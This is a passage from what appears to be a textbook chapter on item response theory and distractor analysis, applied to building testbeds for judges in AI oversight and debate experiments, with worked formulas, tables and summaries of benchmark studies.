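P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the judge's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts choose one, often by setting the average ability to 0. A judge whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. With one unit more ability the chance is 73%, and with one unit less it is 27%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, discusses a special property of this model: the number of right answers contains all the information in the data about a judge's ability, regardless of which items they got right.

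That is only plausible if all items discriminate equally. The two-parameter model adds a slope, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With a slope of 1.5, a judge one unit above the item's difficulty has an 82% chance of being right, compared with 62% if the slope is 0.5. The slope is IRT's measure of discrimination. (Some papers also multiply it by 1.702 inside the formula, for historical reasons, so a slope of 1.5 in one paper may be 0.88 in another.)

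A judge who knows nothing can still guess. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

For a two-option item, c would normally be 0.5. A judge whose ability equals the item's difficulty then has a 75% chance of being right, halfway between the 50% floor and 100%.

### How much one item says about a judge

An item's information measures how precisely an answer to it locates a judge on the ability scale. For all three models it is

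I = a² × ((1 − P)/P) × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²,

where a is 1 in the one-parameter model and c is 0 unless the model has a guessing floor. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of a judge's estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table shows what guessing does to an item with a slope of 1.5.

| Kind of item | Guessing floor, c | Accuracy when ability equals difficulty | Information at that point | Accuracy at which information is highest |
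|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 50% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.34 | 68% |
| Two options | 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 | 81% |

A researcher therefore needs about three two-option items to learn as much about a judge as from one open item, where the judge has to produce the answer, because a right answer to a two-option item may be a lucky guess. The last column implies that two-option items best separate a group of judges when about four in five of the judges get them right.

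But to show that a protocol helps, a testbed needs items on which unaided judges do little better than chance. A judge whose ability is two units below the item's difficulty gets the two-option item right 52% of the time, and the information is only 0.005, so that judge's answers are almost useless for estimating ability. Discrimination is therefore worth measuring only when judges have material that helps them answer, such as a debate or the full story.

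Hard items do not always separate respondents well in other settings either. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports a two-parameter model fitted to 29 AI models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Engineering was the hardest subject (median difficulty 1.65) and had the lowest median slope (0.77). Computer science and AI, one of the two easiest subjects, had a median slope of 2.63.

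### When judges do worse than chance

The guessing floor assumes that judges who don't know the answer choose at random, but a good distractor is designed to draw them to the wrong answer. Suppose that on a two-option item the weakest third of judges are right 30% of the time, the middle third 50% and the strongest third 80%. A curve with a floor of 0.5 can't go below 50%, so the best fit stays near 50% for the first two groups and then rises steeply to 80%. The model would count the weakest judges' extra mistakes as random error and overestimate the slope. Its output would look the same if those judges had been guessing, so it wouldn't show that the distractor fooled 70% of them.

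Leaving out the floor helps with these three groups, but the curve then implies that even weaker judges would be right almost 0% of the time. A judge who understood neither option would probably guess, so accuracy may start at 50%, fall to 30% among judges who know just enough to find the distractor convincing, and then rise to 80%. Models of which option each judge chose can describe this pattern, but none of the curves above can, because each one only rises or, with a negative slope, only falls.

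Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, found a similar pattern when 17 language models marked school pupils' science answers. The models chose among five labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On the hardest fifth of one dataset, Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.1%. Part of the shortfall comes from selection, because Cong and colleagues used the same models' mistakes to identify the hardest answers. But the mistakes were also concentrated on one label, "partially correct", which would not happen with random guessing.

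### What IRT has achieved with AI models

IRT is worth using on AI data because it already seems to work there. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, one- and two-parameter IRT models fit AI benchmark data well, although psychologists developed them for people. In two large studies, the respondents are AI models answering benchmark questions, and judges would have the same role in a testbed.

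Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 41,871 items from 11 capability benchmarks. They trained a neural network to estimate each model's ability and four properties of each item: the slope, the difficulty, the guessing floor and a ceiling, which allows for items that even the best models sometimes miss. Its predictions of whether a model would answer an item correctly were right 80% of the time, against 72% for the best conventional IRT method. They then chose the 1,000 most informative items and ranked the stronger models by their scores on these. This ranking's agreement with human preferences, measured by Kendall's tau (which runs from −1 to 1), was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for a ranking based on all the items.

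The result looks less secure given how few models it rests on. These values of tau are what seven models would give, with 20 of the 21 possible pairs in the right order instead of 13. The whole study had only 12 models, so it estimated four properties of each item from 12 right or wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of their estimates by refitting the network on random subsets of the items, and found correlations with the original slopes of 0.74 to 0.82. That test varied the items but not the models, so it does not show whether 12 other models would have produced similar slopes, which someone choosing items for new judges needs to know.

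Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted two-parameter models to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, 5,255 items in all, and tested their methods on language models left out of the fitting. Three 25-item tests, together under 2% of the items, estimated the language models' main abilities with less error than random selections of the same size. The advantage was larger for strictness in refusing requests (an error of 0.047 against 0.062) than for harm that depends on context (0.065 against 0.067).

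A test that chose each new item based on the model's earlier answers did better still. With about ten items, it estimated scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items did. But with 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was one of the three benchmarks where the test had less error, yet *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found IRT no better than random selection there. The two studies used different models and measured success differently, which may explain the disagreement.

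Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked which IRT model fit the data. The fitted slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the one-parameter model was clearly wrong. Adding a guessing floor improved the fit on at most one benchmark. This result does not apply to two-option testbeds, because the models in this study wrote their own answers instead of choosing between options.

### More than one kind of ability

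Giving each judge a single θ assumes that one ability accounts for success on all the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for safety. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between the results. One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. They called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

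Some of the benchmarks rewarded opposite behaviour. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, so abilities on the two were negatively correlated. In a single safety score, the two would partly cancel out. A suspicious judge creates the same problem in a testbed where judges accept or reject one answer at a time, because willingness to reject is separate from the ability to tell right answers from wrong.

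A testbed that mixes surgery, programming and Lojban may well need more than one ability too. A simple precaution is to fit each subject separately and check whether the same judges do well in all of them. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) compared a single ability across all benchmarks, one ability per benchmark, and several per benchmark in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, and got the best trade-off from one per benchmark.

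Items can also share a story, which links them more closely than sharing a subject does. A judge who misunderstands a story will probably miss several questions about it, so ten questions on one story provide less evidence than ten questions on different stories. Cong and colleagues, who had many pupils' answers to each science question, added a term to the one-parameter model for how well each grader did on each question. A testbed with several items per story can include a similar term for how well each judge does on each story.

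### How many judges the estimates need

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic case for caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They simulated answers using realistic item properties and model abilities from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values, and tested four estimation methods from recent benchmark studies. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. The simulated answers came from standard IRT models. Real answers follow such models only approximately, so they are unlikely to be easier to analyse.

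The failure on large benchmarks also occurs with real data. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) ran a standard IRT program on six benchmarks with answers from 2,211 models, and it failed to reach a solution on four. Few testbeds will have that problem, and they are much more likely to have too few judges.

In simulated classroom tests, estimates of an item's slope and difficulty became much more accurate with more respondents. In *Estimability before accuracy*, the true slopes went no higher than about 2, and the typical error in the slope was 1.29 with 40 examinees, 0.61 with 100 and 0.36 with 200. With 40, the error was large enough to make a useless item look excellent. The errors in difficulty were 0.64, 0.35 and 0.22. These figures exclude runs that failed completely, and only 130 simulated tests gave a usable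 solution with 40 examinees, compared with 299 with 200. In the simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the error fell with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many. Adding items makes the estimates of judges' abilities more precise but does little for the precision of each item's estimates.

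With real data, the most direct check is to split the respondents in half, fit the model to each half and compare the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with their 192 models, picking the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half. In the other half, the same items' slopes were only 28% as steep on the refusal benchmark AdvBench and 38% as steep on HarmBench. This is regression to the mean again, now in discrimination rather than difficulty. Cong and colleagues split their 17 graders and found a correlation of 0.79 between the two sets of difficulties. When they split the pupils' answers instead, the correlation between the two sets of grader abilities was 0.99, because each grader had marked so many answers.

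*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives only very weak evidence that 12 models are enough to estimate IRT difficulties. It estimates difficulties from 12 models, then re-estimates them 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The correlation with the original estimates averaged at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But each new estimate uses 11 of the original 12 models, so a high correlation is expected. Even if every answer had been a coin flip, the proportion of models that got each question right would correlate at √(11/12), or about 0.96, between all 12 models and 11 of them.

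Many IRT programs assume that ability is normally distributed, but a pool of ten small models and three of the strongest available has two separate clusters of ability. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 sets of answers from psychological and educational studies twice, once with this assumption and once without. Reliability, item estimates and individual scores did not all change together, so a stable reliability figure does not show that the item estimates are stable too. A researcher with a clustered pool can run the same comparison and distrust any item whose estimates change much.

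### Working with a small pool of judges

For a few dozen judges, the classical statistics are usually the best choice. Proportion correct, reported with its standard error, measures difficulty well, and the corrected correlation can flag items for rereading even when it is too imprecise to rank them. Proportion correct also stays meaningful when an item does not discriminate. IRT calculates difficulty by dividing by the slope, so the estimate can become enormous as the slope approaches zero, as Takayama and Shimizu warn. If 40% of average judges get an item right, its estimated difficulty is about 4 when the slope is 0.1 and about 8 when the slope is 0.05.

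If the table has gaps, the next step is the one-parameter model. Cong and colleagues chose it over the two-parameter model because it needs only one number per item. It assumes equal slopes, which is almost certainly false, but with few judges this may do less harm than using slopes that are mostly noise. If every judge has answered every item, the model adds little, because it ranks the items by difficulty in the same order as proportion correct does.

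Hierarchical priors make richer models possible by using data from all the items to help estimate each one. Suppose 10 of 30 judges (33%) get an item right, while the other items average 50% and their true values typically lie within 10 points of that. The observed figure is probably low partly by chance, and a hierarchical estimate would be about 41%. The method also pulls extreme slopes towards the average. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) tests it in simulations designed for small samples, and *HBMIRT* (Wagner, Zitzmann and Hecht, 2024) provides software for it. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added simpler priors, with a fixed average and spread, the steepest items kept 68% of their slopes on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, up from 28% and 38%.

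Ruling out negative slopes can hide the items that a researcher most needs to find. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a prior that allows only positive slopes, and Qu and colleagues also rule out negative ones. Under either method, an item with a wrong key will appear to discriminate weakly when it really discriminates in the wrong direction. Takayama and Shimizu, whose method also excludes negative slopes, found slopes of zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items in MMLU. Better models may have done worse on some of these items. Researchers should therefore calculate the corrected correlations before fitting any model with this restriction.

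When the judges are language models, it can also help to record the probability each judge gives to the correct answer, which holds more information than a single right or wrong answer. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. The simulations assumed that a model's average probability equals its chance of being right. But for 22 real models measured both ways, the average probability was lower than the accuracy, so it is safer not to mix the two kinds of data in one table. Models that reason before answering do not provide a comparable probability.

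### Copies of one judge

Running the same models many times does little to enlarge a small pool, because a model that judges an item correctly once will usually do so again. Suppose 12 models each judge an item ten times, giving 120 answers. If these were independent, the standard error at 50% would be under 5 points. If the answers from one model correlate at 0.8, the 120 answers are equivalent to only 120/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 15 independent ones, and the standard error is 13 points. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking a fixed model again may reduce the noise in its own answers but does not add another respondent.

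Repeated runs are still useful for claims about one particular judge, because they show how often that judge gets each item right. They cannot show how well an item discriminates between better and worse judges, even if the runs' answers to the item are correlated with their total scores, because the judge's ability is the same in every run.

Running one model under 40 different prompts creates some real variation, for example between a careful persona and a hasty one. But all 40 personas share that model's knowledge gaps, so an item that falls into one of those gaps will look hard for 40 separate judges even if only that model finds it hard.

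Different models can be near-copies too. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) describes 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard that included 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper treats this redundancy as harmless for estimating item parameters, and difficulties estimated from two groups of 500 models correlated at 0.99. But if both groups included relatives of the same base models, their estimates would agree even where an unrelated model would differ. Assigning each family entirely to one group would be a more convincing test.

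IRT assumes that once ability and item properties are taken into account, one model's mistakes don't help predict another's. Takayama and Shimizu found signs that a model's family also affects which items it gets right. In one school subject, models derived from Mistral formed a distinct band when plotted by ability and average score, which suggests that they succeeded on a different mix of items from other models of similar ability. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about shared mistakes depend heavily on which models and questions are in the dataset, so the result of checking this assumption on one collection of models may not hold for another.

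Hofmann and colleagues excluded fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions of other models before fitting IRT, along with any relatives of the models they planned to test. The same rule suits a pool of model judges, though it may reduce 100 models to a dozen. The researcher should then choose statistics that work for a sample that small.

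## Choosing wrong answers and testing that they work

Difficulty and discrimination are calculated from a table that records only whether each judge answered each item correctly. Two items can therefore have the same difficulty and discrimination but very different distractors. Telling them apart requires what test designers call distractor analysis, in which the researcher records each judge's answer and looks at which judges chose each distractor.

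### Who chose which option

Suppose the Orley item has four options, and 200 judges skim the story for two minutes before choosing one. The researcher ranks the judges by their scores on the other items and compares the weakest quarter, the middle half and the strongest quarter.

| Why Orley refuses to land | All 200 judges | Weakest 50 | Middle 100 | Strongest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The distress call is a lure (key) | 47% | 28% | 48% | 64% |
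| He believes a fever has killed the colonists | 38% | 64% | 38% | 12% |
| He has secret orders not to land | 13% | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| He is allergic to moons | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The simplest check is the share of test-takers who choose each option. By custom, a distractor should attract at least about 5% of them. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) traces this guideline to *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (Haladyna and Downing, 1993) and to a research review, *Developing, Analyzing, and Using Distractors for Multiple-Choice Tests in Education* (Gierl and colleagues, 2017). The guideline doesn't apply to very easy questions, which more than 90% of people get right. When 92% choose the key, only 8% are left to split among three distractors. In the table, the allergy to moons falls below the 5% threshold, and the researcher could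 drop it without losing anything.

The 5% threshold is unreliable in small samples. With 30 judges, a distractor passes if at least two of them choose it. A distractor that 10% of all such judges would choose has an 18% chance of failing, and one that only 3% would choose has a 23% chance of passing.

It is also far too lenient for oversight. Exam writers apply it to students who have studied the subject, most of whom should answer correctly. If only 5% of unaided judges choose the distractor in a two-option item, the naive baseline is 95%, so no protocol can add much.

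The columns for the three groups show whether a distractor attracts weaker readers more than stronger ones. *From Model to Classroom* (2025), an evaluation of machine-written questions in Portuguese, divides students in the same way and applies three rules. The strongest group should choose the key more often than any distractor, the key's share should rise with each stronger group, and every distractor's share should fall. The fever option follows these rules, but the secret orders option doesn't, because its share rises from 6% to 22%. Perhaps the better readers noticed a scene in which Orley opens a sealed message, and the option is more defensible than its author thought. An expert should reread the story with that option in mind.

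A rise like this can also be due to chance. If none of the 300 distractors in a 100-item testbed had a real trend, two or three would still show a rise this large. The rules are even easier to break with smaller groups. *From Model to Classroom* points out that one strong student can break them by choosing an option that no weaker student chose.

With enough judges, the researcher can replace the three groups with a curve for each option, showing how the share of judges who choose it changes with ability. The key's curve should rise. A good distractor's curve may fall throughout, but it may also rise before it falls, because some wrong answers attract only people who know something. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The key is the Sun, and the distractor Saturn appeals to language models with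 partial knowledge. The rule that a distractor's share must fall at every step could reject an option like Saturn, which may be the best distractor in the item. It matters more that the strongest judges have stopped choosing it.

### How many options to write

Exams commonly offer four or five options, but few questions have that many good ones. Haladyna and Downing counted the distractors that performed acceptably in three testing programmes and found that items seldom had more than three useful options. Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research concluded that three options are best in most settings. On average, going from five or four options to three had little or no effect on difficulty, discrimination or score reliability, according to the summary by Rodriguez (2014) in *Distractor functioning in modified items for test accessibility*. His reason was partly practical: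 "in most cases, only three are feasible", as quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018).

These averages depend on which option is removed. Tarrant and Ware compared 41 four-option questions from nursing exams with versions that left out the distractor students had chosen least. Removing an option that nobody chooses should change very little, but removing the most popular distractor can make a hard question easy. Their comparison doesn't measure the size of that effect because it always removed the weakest option.

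The number of options clearly matters when it varies more widely. *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021) analysed 4,479 answers that students gave in an online practice system. Students were most likely to answer correctly with one distractor and least likely with seven. Guessing must explain some of this, since a blind guess is right half the time with two options and an eighth of the time with eight.

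A debate usually needs only one distractor, but writing three or four is worthwhile because research on exams suggests that one or two will fail and their writers can't be sure which. Writing the extra options takes little effort compared with running the debates. The researcher can show all of them to a pilot group and keep the one that works best.

### Bock's nominal response model

The binary item response models treat every wrong answer as the same event. In 1972 R. Darrell Bock published a model that gives each option its own curve. For an item with m options, the probability that a judge of ability θ chooses option k is

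P(k) = e^(aₖθ + cₖ) / (e^(a₁θ + c₁) + e^(a₂θ + c₂) + … + e^(aₘθ + cₘ)).

The intercept cₖ sets how attractive the option is to a judge of average ability, for whom θ is 0. The slope aₖ sets how the option's appeal changes with ability, compared with the other options. Adding the same number to every slope or every intercept doesn't change the choice probabilities, so analysts usually make the slopes sum to zero and do the same for the intercepts. The model is called the nominal response model because it treats the options as names, with no order from worst to best.

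The model predicts that strong enough judges will prefer the option with the largest slope, so that option should be the key. If a distractor has a larger slope than the key, an expert should check the item.

To see how the model works, suppose the question about the young man with a collapsed lung has three options: pneumothorax (the key), with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0; pulmonary embolism, with a slope of 0 and an intercept of 0.6; and asthma, with a slope of −1 and an intercept of −0.6. The table gives the resulting probabilities, rounded to the nearest percent.

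| | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (key) | 2% | 30% | 80% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 30% | 54% | 20% |
| Asthma | 67% | 16% | 1% |
| **Extra information from knowing which wrong answer** | **+333%** | **+40%** | **+4%** |

Students who know very little connect breathlessness with asthma. Those who know more recognise that sudden chest pain suggests something else, and many of them choose embolism. The curve for embolism rises and then falls, even though its slope parameter is constant, because the weakest students mostly choose asthma and the strongest mostly choose the correct answer.

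The last row shows how much more information about ability the chosen option gives than a mark of right or wrong. Nearly all students at ability −2 get the item wrong, so a score of zero gives almost no information about which of them are weaker. Knowing whether they chose asthma or the embolism gives a good deal more. Strong students give few wrong answers to distinguish, so the gain almost disappears.

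With two options, the gain is zero. There is only one wrong answer, so a researcher who knows that a judge was wrong also knows which answer the judge chose. Bock's formula then reduces to the two-parameter model. The formula is therefore useful for building a testbed mainly during the pilot, while each item still has three or more options.

With some tempting distractors, accuracy first falls below the guessing level and then rises as ability increases. Bock's model can't produce this curve for the correct answer without an extra term for guessing. *Distractor Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests* (Haberman, Liu and Lee, 2019) applies the model and two alternatives to an international language test, and researchers who find that Bock's model fits badly could try those alternatives.

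### What wrong answers reveal about language models

Fei and colleagues adapted Bock's model to language models and tried it with 189 of them on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. Instead of one choice per question, they recorded the probability that each language model gave to every option. They also added terms for three ways that language models differ regardless of what they know. Some concentrate their probability on one option more than others do. Some prefer certain positions in the list. And when a question is too hard for a language model, its answers may drift towards a default pattern. This third term accounts for guessing, which Bock's model has no term for.

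On average, recording which distractor was chosen added 101% to the information from correctness alone. The gain was positive on all 14 benchmarks. The adapted model also predicted which option a language model would favour on held-out questions. It was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Bock's original model and 64.3% for the best binary model.

The 101% figure comes from the fitted curves, so it is only as reliable as the fit. Fei and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test by estimating some models' abilities from their wrong answers alone. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking based on all the data, so wrong answers evidently carry information about ability. But a ranking based only on which questions each model got right correlated at 0.98. With tens of thousands of questions, correctness already ranks the models nearly perfectly, so the extra information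 from wrong answers should matter mainly when there are few questions.

Without the adjustments, the extra detail about wrong answers made the ability estimates worse than simply counting right ones. Fei and colleagues compared each method's estimates with a public leaderboard based on people's preferences, using the 48 models that appeared in both. Plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the leaderboard. Bock's original model had a correlation of 0.77 with the full probabilities and 0.83 with single choices, and the adapted version reached 0.92.

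Several features of the study limit its usefulness for building an oversight testbed. The probabilities came from the first token of each answer, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they reflect something like a first impression. A judge that reads a debate and thinks before deciding may reject a distractor it first found attractive, or fall for one that needed some reasoning to seem right. For such judges, it is better to record the final choice over repeated runs. Some of the commercial systems also reported only the 20 likeliest tokens, and the study treated any option missing from that list as having no appeal. The study's model, like the simpler ones, assumes a single ability. Its questions also had 5.82 options on average, which leaves much more room for informative mistakes than a typical testbed does.

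The study also reports useful results after fitting the questions on only five language models. It tested whether the fitted model could predict which questions other language models would get right. Because it did not check whether a different five would have produced the same curve for each distractor, it doesn't show that a small pool of judges is enough to estimate those curves. Bock's model has six parameters for a four-option item, compared with two in the two-parameter model, so a plain table of choices is usually safer with a few dozen judges.

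### From four options to two

Most debate experiments start with four-option questions and keep two of the options. Michael and colleagues kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that QuALITY's readers had most often voted the best distractor. Pang and colleagues had collected these votes from the readers who had no time limit. Each reader voted among the options they had not chosen.

The readers did not agree much. The median Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.21 for these votes and 0.71 for the answers themselves. Pang and colleagues describe the votes as subjective and noisy. Michael and colleagues took 59% of their questions from the part of QuALITY where only three readers voted on each question. If three people vote at random among three distractors, one distractor gets at least two votes 78% of the time, so a majority is weak evidence that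 a distractor is especially tempting.

The voters had also read the story, so they could not easily tell what would tempt a judge who had not. They may have thought the cleverest distractor was one that gets a detail of the final scene slightly wrong, but a judge who has not read that scene has no reason to prefer it to the others. QuALITY's hurried readers are closer to the judge's position, and their mistakes show which wrong options people actually chose. A pilot with unaided judges would give even better evidence.

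Khan and colleagues used the same votes, but they also wanted a strong distractor because a debater has to argue for it. They found that language models assigned to an indefensible answer often conceded or admitted the errors in their own argument, and prompting did not stop this. The judge then picks the right answer easily, which makes debate look more effective than it is. QuALITY's best distractors reduce this problem because a long story usually contains passages that seem to support them. It was much harder to write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer to MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

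A distractor has to tempt unaided judges and give a debater something to argue. In a pilot, the researcher can measure these separately by recording what share of unaided judges choose the distractor and how often the debater assigned to it concedes.

Khan and colleagues also read through the pairs they gave to human judges and removed questions that no longer made sense with two options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. When people saw only the question and the two remaining answers, they chose correctly 60% of the time. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 questions, but it suggests that some pairs still favoured the correct answer for people, even with the readers' favourite distractors.

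Across their nine tasks, Kenton and colleagues generally chose the wrong answer at random, but for QuALITY they reused Khan and colleagues' pairs, which contain the best distractor. Debate helped judges on the tasks with a hidden text, including QuALITY, and made little or no difference on most of the others. The hidden text is surely the main reason for this difference. But a random distractor is usually weaker, which raises judges' unaided scores and leaves less room for debate to help, so part of the contrast between QuALITY and MMLU could come from how the researchers picked the wrong answers.

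### Predicting the two-option baseline

A researcher can use a four-option pilot to estimate how much the choice of distractor matters. Suppose 100 new judges answer without seeing any of the Orley story, and 45 choose the lure (the correct answer), 40 the fever, 12 the secret orders and 3 the allergy. If the researcher keeps only the lure and the fever, the expected naive baseline is 53%, because 45 of the 85 judges who chose one of those two were right.

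| Distractor that stays | Share of judges in the pilot | Expected naive baseline | Range if displaced judges may go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 40% | 53% | 45–60% |
| Secret orders | 12% | 79% | 45–88% |
| Allergy to moons | 3% | 94% | 45–97% |
| **One of the three at random** | | **75%** | **45–82%** |

On the same questions, with the same correct answers, unaided judges are right three times in four when the distractor is random, but only slightly more than half the time when it is the strongest one.

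This calculation assumes that people's relative preferences stay fixed, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Judges preferred the lure to the fever by 45 to 40 when there were four options, so the calculation splits the 15 judges whose options were removed in the same proportion. Bock's formula relies on the same assumption. For judges of the same ability, deleting an option removes one term from the denominator but leaves the ratio between any two remaining options unchanged. A good fit to four-option data therefore can't show that the assumption will hold when there are two.

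It fails most obviously when two options are similar. Suppose the third option had said that the colonists starved. Its 12 supporters would already believe that everyone on the moon is dead, so most would probably switch to the fever. If all 12 did, the baseline would be about 46%. The opposite can also happen. Some judges may have chosen the lure only because two similar answers made them suspicious, and they may be less sure of it once one of those answers is removed.

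The last column of the table shows how much the prediction depends on the assumption. It assumes only that judges who chose one of the two remaining options would choose it again, so the judges whose option was removed could all choose the distractor or all choose the key. For the fever item there are only 15 of these judges, so the prediction can't be far wrong. For the allergy item there are 52, and the pilot gives almost no evidence of what they would choose. Keeping the most popular distractor makes the item harder and its difficulty easier to predict.

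Some evidence suggests that removing an option does more than change the odds of a lucky guess. *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) compared psychology students who took four-option tests in one semester with another class that took three-option tests in the next. More than half of the questions were otherwise identical. The three-option class scored higher even after a correction for guessing. That correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, which good distractors are designed to prevent. The second class may also have been stronger.

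The best test is to randomly assign new judges to see either all four options or one of the possible pairs, then compare the pairs' scores with the predictions. A single item is not enough, because the standard error with 100 judges is 5 points. Over 50 items, with 100 judges for each version, the average difference between prediction and result would have a standard error of about one point. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average, so items with similar distractors are worth checking separately. The test is easier to run with model judges, because the same model can judge both versions without remembering the four options when it sees the pair.

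As with questions selected for difficulty, new judges should provide the final baseline, because chance usually inflates the most popular distractor's share in a pilot. If three distractors would each attract 20% of all judges, the most popular one in a pilot with 30 judges will attract about 27% of them on average.

### Wrong answers from people and from models

Researchers can take distractors from an existing benchmark, ask experts to write them, have a language model generate them, or collect real model mistakes. Experts can target a particular misunderstanding and explain why the option is wrong, but they are slow and expensive. Models can produce dozens of candidates in seconds, but researchers then have to check them.

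Researchers have not settled how to check distractors without test-takers. In *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery found no agreement on how to evaluate generated distractors, and report that results from the usual methods sometimes don't match how the distractors perform in real exams. Some researchers use question-answering models in place of students. If the judges in an oversight testbed are models of the same kind, this may measure how the distractors affect them directly rather than approximate it.

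Models that write distractors may be unusually vulnerable to them. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for its own benchmark, which tests whether models can answer questions in the manner of writers from 1831 to 1930. Two small open models wrote many of the wrong answers. Those two might do badly when they are scored by the probability they assign to each answer, because the wrong answers are in their own style. The safest rule is that a model that writes distractors should not also be a judge.

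The simplest way to generate a distractor is to change the right answer mechanically. For PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, Kenton and colleagues took the correct reasoning and negated statements in it, changing "is" to "is not". The result is certain to be wrong, but a judge can reject it by checking a single altered line against the facts given in the problem, and few models would make so many mistakes of that kind on their own.

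For GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the researchers used real errors instead. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, write 32 short programs for each problem. They ran the programs and chose one that gave the right result as the key and one that gave a different result as the distractor. The distractor comes from an actual attempt to solve the problem, so it resembles what a supervisor would have to catch. The method works only on problems where the model fails at least once in 32 attempts, and it captures only the kinds of mistakes that model makes. Current judges may easily spot errors from a model this old.

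### When a distractor attracts too many people

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-written distractors within the same questions. Its benchmark, NEST, consists of 12-second video clips of young children, mostly with the adults looking after them. One type of question asks how a person in the clip responds to another person's action. Each question of this type has a correct answer, one wrong answer written by a trained human annotator and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B.

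Seventeen models answered 896 of these questions and made 7,645 mistakes. The human-written distractors accounted for 22.1% of the mistakes, compared with the 33.3% expected if the models had chosen all three distractors equally often. Each generated distractor accounted for 39% on average. The human-written share was similar for models from the Qwen family (21.0%) and for the others (22.9%), so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on whether the model being tested is from the same family as the model that wrote the distractors.

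Huynh and colleagues take this as evidence that the generated distractors are challenging alternatives. Another possible explanation is that some of the distractors are correct. Qwen received the correct answer and other notes about the clip but only five frames of the video, so it could easily have described a glance or gesture that really took place between two of those frames. The human annotators had watched the whole clip and were asked for a reaction that did not occur. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish that every option is valid, and they did not record how many generated options they rejected or revised during review.

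Other figures in the paper suggest that this explains only part of the difference. Human experts who watched the silent clips agreed with the key on 94% of a sample of 108 such questions. Even if the remaining 6% all had a generated distractor that was really correct, and every model chose it every time, the human-written options would still have attracted about 29% of the mistakes. Most of the gap down to 22% would remain unexplained. The experts' agreement is not conclusive, since a person can pick the best answer while thinking that another is also defensible, but many of the generated distractors seem both wrong and tempting.

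Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from a large share of errors alone, and choosing distractors for their popularity makes the problem worse. Suppose 5% of candidate distractors are arguably correct and attract more judges than any ordinary wrong answer. If the researcher writes three candidates for each question and keeps the most popular, 14% of the items will have an arguably correct distractor.

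Judges who have the full story can show whether a distractor works. Suppose that 40% of unaided judges choose it. If only 3% of judges with the full story do, it is a good distractor. If 25% do, either the question is hard even for informed readers or the option is at least partly defensible. Experts can then assess separately whether each option is true, false or impossible to determine, without seeing the answer key. Asking them only for the best answer would miss an option that is second best but still defensible.

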